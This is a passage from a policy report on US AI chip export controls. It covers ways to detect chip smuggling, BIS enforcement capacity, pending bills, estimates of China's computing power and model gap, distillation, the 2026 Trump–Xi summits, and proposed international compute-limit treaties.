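| Random return of chips | Chips no longer in the country | Swapped serial numbers; replicas | Moderate | High |
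| Location by signal delay | Working chips outside the permitted area | Rerouted signals; chips that are switched off | Light once running | High |

Checking paperwork costs little because exporters already produce most of it. An auditor can pick a hundred serial numbers at random and follow each chip from the factory to the data centre through invoices, shipping records and warehouse logs. This catches careless sellers, but a smuggler who controls a front company can forge the last few documents. Ownership screening is better at exposing the front company because it uses company registers and other records that the buyer did not write. But it works only before the sale, so it cannot catch a legitimate customer who decides to resell six months later.

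BIS has too few staff to run many of these checks, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors. That would add inspectors quickly, but an auditor paid by the exporter has a reason to overlook violations. BIS would need to choose the auditors or rotate them, and repeat some audits itself.

### Inspections and random samples

Physical inspections can miss evasion if inspectors check only labels. According to the Supermicro indictment, the defendants fooled inspectors by setting up non-working copies of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm.

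Inspectors can check that chips are genuine by switching the machines on. Modern AI chips hold a secret cryptographic key, so a working chip can prove its identity in a way that a sticker can't. Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be there. The US Bureau of Industry and Security has records of what exporters shipped, but most buyers don't have to keep a current inventory for it, so an operator can claim that missing servers are at another site.

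Random return requests avoid much of the travel. BIS would choose serial numbers from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would check them and send them back. If a share *f* of the owner's chips is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* includes at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At Megaspeed the apparent shortfall was 50,000 of 136,000 chips, or 37%. If those chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see ten chips chosen at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one gone. Small thefts are harder to catch. When 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including a missing one, and a 95% chance requires a sample of about 300. Even 300 chips is about 0.2% of Megaspeed's purchases, less than the share of chips that an American supercomputing centre replaces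 each year because they break (about 0.45%).

The scheme needs embassy staff who can recognise a replica and a register of who owns which chip. No such register exists. Removing one chip may stop a whole server until a spare arrives, so Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS lend replacements. They would start the scheme in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

### Finding a chip by the speed of its reply

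A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so the reply time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

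A reply after 10 milliseconds means the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and the equipment takes time to respond.

Whether 1,000 km is accurate enough depends on the landmark's position. The island of Hainan in southern China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least about 20 milliseconds to reply to a landmark in Singapore, and a 10-millisecond reply rules out that location. Bangkok is only a little over 800 km from the Chinese border, so a 10-millisecond reply to a landmark there would not rule out a chip in China. The Thai data centre would need to reply within 8 milliseconds, or the checker would need a landmark closer to it.

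Most errors make a chip look too far away, which is safer than making it look too close. Network congestion, for example, causes false alarms about chips that are in the right place, but a second test can settle these. A smuggler gains nothing by delaying the signal, because a slow reply never proves that a chip is in the right place. Replies that look too fast are more dangerous. A checker who draws tighter circles by assuming that signals take ordinary, indirect internet routes could mistake a distant chip on a fast private line for a local one. Using the speed of light in fibre as the limit removes most of this risk but makes the circles larger. The method also fails if somebody extracts a chip's key or takes over a landmark.

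A chip in a crate cannot respond to the check, and smugglers usually move chips before anyone installs them. The check therefore works only if owners must register each chip soon after delivery and inspectors treat a missing response as a reason to visit. Developing the software would cost under $1 million, and running the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to figures cited by Avellar and Grunewald. Even $12.5 million is less than 0.3% of what Megaspeed's hardware cost. Researchers have built a crude version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for Blackwell chips. Nvidia's version is optional, so a company that plans to smuggle chips will not opt in.

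### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

More ambitious proposals would build the controls into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed case containing the AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" that monitors everything going in and out. If anyone forces the case open, the device wipes its secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. The processor could report the chip's approximate location or refuse to run outside a permitted area. It could also require an unexpired licence for large computations.

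Investigators now have to find a smuggled chip before they can do anything about it. If chips needed a new licence every three months, a smuggled one would stop working within that time even if investigators never found it, unless its new owner could defeat the lock.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure, and the design needs years of research. It would not affect chips already in use. Buyers also have reason to dislike hardware that a foreign government could switch off. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, and Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors. If the US required such locks, some foreign customers might choose slower chips without them. The US could reduce that risk by requiring only location reports, but it would then have to act on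 them.

### BIS's resources and the bills in Congress

BIS also enforces export controls on thousands of other products. In 2024 it had a budget of about $191 million, fewer than 600 staff and roughly a dozen export control officers posted abroad. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal year 2027, about a tenth of what one customer, Megaspeed, spent on Nvidia hardware. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that this would be enough.

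The two departments also claim an "eighteen-fold increase" in export-control penalties over the Biden administration, without giving a dollar figure. It is unclear what they are comparing. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for sales to Huawei, so eighteen times the total under Biden would be at least $5.4 billion. The largest recent cases have been far smaller, such as the design-software company Cadence's July 2025 agreement to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university.

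The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, would require some of the checks described above. If it became law, the Commerce Department would have a year to require every exported AI chip to have a mechanism for revealing diversion. Commerce could choose location signals, but could also accept audits or statements from companies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that the committee's text calls for "periodic" inspections, which would allow visits that the owner can predict. The Supermicro indictment shows why this is a serious weakness, although Commerce could still order surprise visits when it writes the details.

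The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing and Nvidia did not comment, but Nvidia's work on location software makes his account believable.

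The bill is one of three on chip security that senators are considering adding to the annual defence act, which Congress almost always passes. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of bills on December 3, including this one, to tighten controls on chip sales to China. Another proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS explicit power over cloud rental.

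### When smuggling still pays

A simple calculation shows how likely punishment must be to deter a smuggler. Suppose someone buys chips for $100 million. Epoch AI reports that restricted chips can sell in China for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so the smuggler gains $50 million to $100 million before expenses. Smuggling pays on average whenever

gain > chance of paying the penalty × penalty

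The next table gives the penalty that would cancel the gain, assuming that the smuggler sells the chips before anyone notices.

| Chance of paying the penalty | Penalty needed if the chips sell for 1.5 times their price | Penalty needed if they sell for twice their price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 million | $1 billion |
| 25% | $200 million | $400 million |
| 50% | $100 million | $200 million |
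| 80% | $63 million | $125 million |

The maximum civil penalty in a case this large is twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million here. A 25% chance of paying it would barely deter smuggling at the lower price and would not deter it at the higher one. The real chance is probably lower, because 25% is a guess at the share of diversion that is detected, and many detected cases end without a fine. If half of the detected smugglers paid the maximum, the expected penalty would be $25 million, at most half the gain.

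A court cannot collect $200 million from a front company with an empty bank account. Prison, with a maximum of 20 years per violation, is a stronger threat to individuals, but only to those American police can arrest. Losing future chip supplies is a greater threat to a real cloud company, but delay weakens it, because an operator who expects 17 more months of business before being listed can use that time to earn money and move assets.

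Repeated smuggling is riskier than the table suggests. Someone who sends ten shipments, each with a 25% chance of discovery, has about a 6% chance of getting all ten through unnoticed, and investigators who find one shipment often uncover earlier ones. This favours many small operators over one large one, which makes the trade harder to police but limits how many chips a single buyer can collect.

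Better location checks would deter smuggling more than higher fines would, because smugglers can hide their money but can't easily fake a missing chip's response. If the checks raised the chance of paying the maximum penalty from 25% to 50%, smugglers would have to charge twice the manufacturer's price, instead of 1.5 times, to break even. Some Chinese buyers have already paid that much, and a developer with state backing might pay more, so better enforcement may reduce smuggling without ending it.

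## Judging what the controls have done

China has far more AI computing power now than in October 2022, when the American controls began, but purchases have risen almost everywhere, so this growth doesn't show that the controls failed. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A country that kept pace would have bought about six times as much in late 2026 as in late 2024. If its purchases only tripled, it would have bought about half as much as it would have by keeping pace. It is more useful to compare China with what it would have been without the controls, though nobody can observe that.

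Anyone who tries to estimate it has to allow for several complications.

| Complication | How it makes the controls look | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles | Weaker at first | Companies use up old stock before a ban affects them |
| Smuggling | Weaker | The count includes chips that the rules forbade |
| Rental abroad | Stronger, if the count goes by location | A chip in Malaysia can serve a company in Beijing |
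| Domestic chips | Weaker | They replace some of the missing imports |
| Changing rules | Hard to say | Washington banned some chips and later allowed better ones |
| Chinese import limits | Stronger | Companies went without chips that Washington had approved |
| Lack of money | Stronger | Chinese developers might have bought fewer chips anyway |

Chinese AI firms' limited revenue gets too little attention in judging what the controls have done. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of its estimates, puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Even with no controls, those firms could not have matched American spending without a great deal of outside money.

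### Three counts of China's computing power

In its newest estimate, from October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production figures to calculate that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. An older Epoch AI count of large clusters put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15% as of May 2025. The two counts use different methods, so the difference between 15% and 10% is not evidence that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026) also warns that the Chinese cluster figures are a lower bound, because they cover only systems that researchers could verify.

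ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies can use 2.8 million H100 equivalents, including chips they rent abroad, with a 90% interval from 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That is 14% of a world total of 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%.

A rough calculation suggests that the controls have cut China's stock of AI chips by about 30%. In 2023 Nvidia said that China and a few smaller markets brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept a fifth of the world's AI chips, it would have had 4 million H100 equivalents instead of 2.8 million. Without the roughly 660,000 that smugglers are thought to have supplied, it would have had about 2.1 million, and the cut would have been nearly half.

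The starting figure could be too high or too low. Buying ahead of an expected ban in 2023 raised Chinese companies' share, but the 2022 rule had already lowered it by keeping the best chips from them. American cloud companies have also increased their spending so much since then that China's share would probably have fallen without the controls. A loss of about a third is a reasonable guess, but the evidence would also fit a much smaller one.

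The difference is greater between the largest data centres. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's data. For a leading training run, a country's total computing power matters less than the number of good chips one developer can use together.

### What Huawei can make

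In a 2026 report on Huawei's plans, Epoch AI estimates that the company will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so its output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. This puts Huawei's output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of the estimate.

Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI worked out Huawei's output from the memory it could obtain:

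| Huawei chip | Units in 2026 | Where the memory comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Old stocks of Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Chinese firms had stored more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stocks to run out during 2026. At the end of 2025, the control's main effect was still a year away, so someone who judged it then by Huawei's continuing production might have called it useless. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

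Fabrication is the slower problem to fix. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy EUV machines. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Huawei can compensate by putting more silicon in each package, but bigger packages fail more often and each failure costs more. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, based on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be at most 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

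The Council on Foreign Relations published a similar estimate in an article arguing that the export controls should stay. Even on assumptions that the article calls very aggressive, Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Both estimates measure how much arithmetic the chips can do, which understates how useful Huawei's chips are for running models. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2028 output at 3.2% of Nvidia's when measured by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% when measured by arithmetic. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

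### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the most carefully described method. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solved. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 12 times the odds of solving any given task.

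Most of that difference came from tests that are hard to prepare for. On one public mathematics competition, DeepSeek's V4 scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private programming test that CAISI built, the scores were 44% and 78%. V4 appeared about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose, and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI is an American agency with an interest in the answer, but it had committed to its tests before seeing the results.

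A later assessment by CAISI (2026) covered GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Moonshot then released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* gives a more cautious estimate and warns that the model probably does better on benchmarks than in practice. A joint British and American test supports that caution, at least for hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the newest leading models.

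Other estimates give the gap as a percentage of test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a figure from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, reports a later one.

| Estimate | Date | Chinese models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | The best at each time | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
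| DeepSeek's own tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Level with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 |
| Mowshowitz | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | At least 4 months, probably 6 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | The best | 6% |
| China Daily | October 2026 | The best | About 3% |

Percentage-point gaps between models' test scores are the least informative measure, because they shrink as a test gets old. A model that scores 90% is only five points behind one that scores 95%, but it makes twice as many mistakes.

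Measuring the gap between Chinese and American models in months can also mislead. As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the result depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line. For example, Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open models, many of them Chinese, were four months and 8 points behind the best closed ones on its index. But the leading models had been gaining about 14 points a year, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

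Most of the careful estimates fall between four and eight months, close to the average since 2023. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that the gap might reach nine. A big loss of computing power is compatible with such a modest delay. If effective compute grows 15× a year, a developer with half as much compute as its rival would trail by

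ln(2) / ln(15) = 0.26 years, or about three months

A country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would trail by ten months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that both countries have equally good methods and that nothing else matters. But it suggests that even strict chip controls may give the leader a lead of months, while Amodei's plan for pacing AI needs a lead of a year or two.

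### The H200s that stayed in Hong Kong

Washington's offer of H200 chips tested whether selling access gives the seller influence. After the January 2026 rule, Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Beijing then required its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first approved deliveries to August. Each company's American licence reportedly covered up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* says they had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

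By November, several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong. On November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter. She said it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason.

These figures are hard to reconcile. At about $27,000 a chip, the price reported when sales were first planned, $2.4 billion would buy some 90,000 H200s. Either most of the 600,000 came from earlier quarters, or Nvidia had not yet counted them as sold, or the 600,000 figure is too high. If that figure is right, Beijing was keeping out computing power equal to about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

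The H200 case shows that Beijing can refuse the dependence on American chips that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had promoted. It let in enough H200s to relieve some Chinese companies and kept the rest out, which protected demand for Huawei's chips. American policy gave Beijing a reason to refuse. Washington allowed sales of the H20, required licences for them in April 2025, then allowed them again within months, so a Chinese company that built its plans around Nvidia could not count on next year's supply. Beijing may also have been holding out for better chips. Either way, Washington gained little by offering older chips, even though Chinese companies wanted them.

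It also complicates any later study of the controls. At least since August, part of China's chip shortage has been Beijing's own choice.

### Did scarcity slow China or redirect it?

Chinese developers have often said that they lack computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 report on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to less training compute. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which Liang reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. That ratio fits the published speeds of the Ascend 950 and the B200. The allocation would be equivalent to about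 9,000 H100s, fewer than the 10,000 H200s that several of China's internet companies had each received.

A founder who is asking for money or chips has a reason to stress shortages. DeepSeek's experience with Huawei's chips is better evidence because the company lost time on it. According to Epoch AI's report on Huawei, DeepSeek tried to train a model on the chips and Huawei sent its own engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

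The opposing view is that shortage made Chinese developers better at using what they had. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that they turned to efficient designs and open release because these let them build on one another's work. The most detailed evidence comes from *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* by Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), which looks at "forks", the copies of a project that developers make to work on it, on the code-sharing site GitHub. Around four American policy announcements between 2022 and 2024, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The difference is about one extra copy of each project every seven or eight weeks.

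Jin and colleagues describe an association, and their study does not establish that the controls caused this. They also did not know where developers lived, so they assigned forks made before 6 p.m. to China and later ones to the United States. If those hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the "Chinese" group includes forks made during Europe's working day and the American morning. One of the four announcements was the CHIPS and Science Act, which mainly subsidises American industry. Another was the rule of December 2024, and DeepSeek released its V3 model 24 days later, so developers may have been responding to the model.

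Jin and colleagues also report that Chinese researchers turned towards efficiency after 2022, with more papers on smaller models and cheaper training. But they compare the number of efficiency papers instead of efficiency's share of each country's AI research. If China and the United States had each published 100 papers on efficiency in 2022, and China's AI research had then doubled in every field while America's grew by a fifth, China would lead by 80 papers without having changed its emphasis. They also find that Chinese AI research grew much faster than American research.

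Company-level studies offer more evidence about costs than about AI. Han, Jiang and Mei (2024), whom Jin and colleagues cite, used patents to measure how far American and Chinese technology had separated, and found that Chinese firms in fields that separated more had more patents but lower productivity and market value. Their data cover roughly the first two decades of the century, before the chip controls. Crosignani and colleagues (2024), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that American suppliers lost about $130 billion in market value when their Chinese customers came under export controls. They saw no sign that the suppliers replaced those customers with others at home or in allied countries.

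The controls probably both reduced China's computing power and gave its developers a stronger reason to use it efficiently. There is better evidence that China lost chips than that the shortage made its developers more efficient. China's push to make its own chips has not made up for the lost imports, since much of Huawei's output still depends on foreign memory. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so American companies with far more chips can make the same efficiency gains.

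### Copying through distillation

Chip controls do almost nothing to prevent distillation, which means training one AI model on another's answers. On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The practice is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended it as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

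Distillation needs very little compute. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Suppose each exchange produced 5,000 tokens, or 80 billion in all, and a developer used them to train a model with 32 billion active weights. The standard formula gives

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^10) ≈ 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP

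The 758 H100s that a Chinese company may still rent from an overseas data centre could do the copying in about 14 hours. The developer needs a good model to start with, and training that model takes far more compute.

Sources disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Reuters quotes an unnamed American official who called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, and two people familiar with Chinese developers who called it one factor among several. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled", and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may explain its weakness at hacking. Kimi's uneven results fit that explanation, but a developer that trained little on hacking would get the same pattern.

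### Has anyone slowed down?

The chip rules have not slowed American developers, since they do not limit what those developers may train at home. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length. Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind as progress accelerated, which means their own progress has accelerated too. The controls have therefore not visibly slowed Chinese models, though these might have improved faster without them.

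Every model at the top of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. The controls may have helped preserve that lead, but American companies also had more money and an earlier start.

The controls also did not clearly reduce the world's supply of AI computing power. For most of this period, buyers wanted more of Nvidia's best chips than TSMC could make, so chips barred from China could be sold elsewhere. The H200s in Hong Kong are an exception, since they were idle because the Chinese government would not let them in. If there really are 600,000, they equal about 2.6% of Nvidia's 2026 output.

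## Turning one-sided controls into an agreement

### What the 2026 summits produced

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026, and they expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The meetings have given the two governments new ways to talk about AI, but neither has agreed to limit it.

In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that both governments had confirmed the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, but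 it saw no major breakthroughs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had pressed for the channel, also planned an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

An incident channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. If an AI agent run by a Chinese company accidentally broke into an American power company's network, a quick call might persuade Washington that the break-in was unintentional. But the company would have to tell Beijing first, and Beijing would have to be willing to admit what had happened.

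After the Shenzhen meeting on November 19, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. He called this "very important", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. An officer who approves a machine's target list after three seconds is still involved in the decision, and no foreign inspector could tell how long the officer thought about it.

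The leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's official account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), does not include that phrase but reports that Xi called for cooperation to keep AI under human control. The same day, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump took a much less cooperative position.

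The American rule on remote access to chips also took effect on November 19. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, so Bessent's department was restricting China's access to computing power while he negotiated with China on AI safety.

### Were the chip controls up for trade?

China wanted relief from the controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded in May that Beijing hoped to head off new American export controls. In November the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said China needed to "stop this spiral" of controls, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, and the suspension of China's ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later that month.

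Some American supporters of the controls feared that Trump would give them up. IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump's China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026) cites a New York Times report of these fears, but notes that they do not show he intended to. No concession followed. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reported no new agreement on advanced technology, and Bessent said the H200 remained the best chip China could buy under licence.

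The trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Data centres that already rent to large Chinese customers have until February 17 to get licences. The two governments could therefore include remote access in their next deal before the rule affects most existing contracts.

The best argument for trading chip controls is that relief from them is one of the few things the United States can offer that China wants and that bears directly on AI. Chatham House also argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. If so, Washington would get more for the controls now than in five years.

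The best argument against relaxing the controls as part of a trade is that China could take back its concession more easily than the United States could. China could go back overnight on a promise to limit training, but the United States could not recall half a million chips. More chips in China would also leave the United States less time to react if China broke an agreement. And a trade might do nothing for AI safety. If Washington relaxed the controls in exchange for soybean purchases, for example, American farmers would gain and both countries would develop AI faster.

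A promise of easier licences is also a weak concession. China agreed in 2025 to make rare-earth licences easier to get, but IANS cites an analysis showing that American imports of the restricted metals and compounds from China averaged 19.3 tonnes a month between November 2025 and September 2026, compared with 76.8 tonnes before the restrictions. A better agreement would specify how much will be supplied and by when.

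Relaxing the controls makes sense if China accepts limits on AI in return that the United States can check, and if the first concessions are easy to reverse. Rented computing power is a better first concession than exported chips, because a data centre can disconnect a customer in minutes.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most complete proposal for an agreement based on compute comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping AI from becoming more capable until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. People could keep using today's models.

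| Part of the agreement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Clusters above 16 H100s or the equivalent | Must be in a monitored site |
| New chips | Tracked from the factory |
| Research on more capable AI, or on ways to evade monitoring | Restricted |

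The limit of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, helps enforce the limits on training. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s take 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and five years to perform 10^24. An unregistered cluster of this size could therefore train a model that requires approval without getting it, but could not quickly train a banned one.

Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues propose that they combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity data, whistleblowers and intelligence work, then move the chips into monitored sites. Inspectors would have constant physical access at first and check whether chips were training new models or running old ones. Tamper-resistant monitoring devices on the chips could later replace some of the inspectors and allow more kinds of use.

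The plan limits research because better training methods would otherwise make a model trained with 10^24 operations more dangerous every year. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. The research limits are probably the most intrusive part of the plan, since they regulate what scientists may work on, not just what they may build.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council that other powerful states could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and that someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years if both countries did. They therefore propose offering other states security and access to AI for permitted uses, and imposing export controls, sanctions and visa bans on those that refuse. Members would also "disrupt" superintelligence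 projects if necessary, which could mean sabotage or military force. Governments would want that clarified before signing.

Scher and colleagues think the plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in late 2025. They concede that the political will did not exist, and that the plan would end the American lead, expose sensitive information and impose heavy costs on industry. They accept these drawbacks because they think superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. A government that put that risk at 1% might prefer a much looser limit.

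### How strict should the limit be?

Other proposals set the threshold for a ban 10 to 1,000 times higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025.

| Proposal | Approval or monitoring above | Ban above | Maximum speed |
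|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | None |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) |
| Aguirre | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) |

A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP would have stopped DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. A ban above 10^25 would allow new models trained with twice as much compute as gpt-oss-120B. If efficiency improves 3× a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP today achieves what needed about 3 × 10^24 when Scher and colleagues published their plan.

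A ban at 10^27 FLOP would affect only the leading developers. The largest training runs of early 2025 used at least 10^26 FLOP, and if the largest runs have kept growing about 5× a year, they now exceed 10^27. Miotti and colleagues' speed limit may be stricter than their ban. If it covers all the hardware in a training run, a developer at the limit would need eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Under Aguirre's speed limit, the same run would take 289 days.

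### Stopping escape, controlling new chips and finding hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems. Inspectors must stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, stop new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and find the sites that are already hidden.

They think the first two are manageable. At a monitored site, inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training job to check that it produces the declared result. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track each chip until it is installed.

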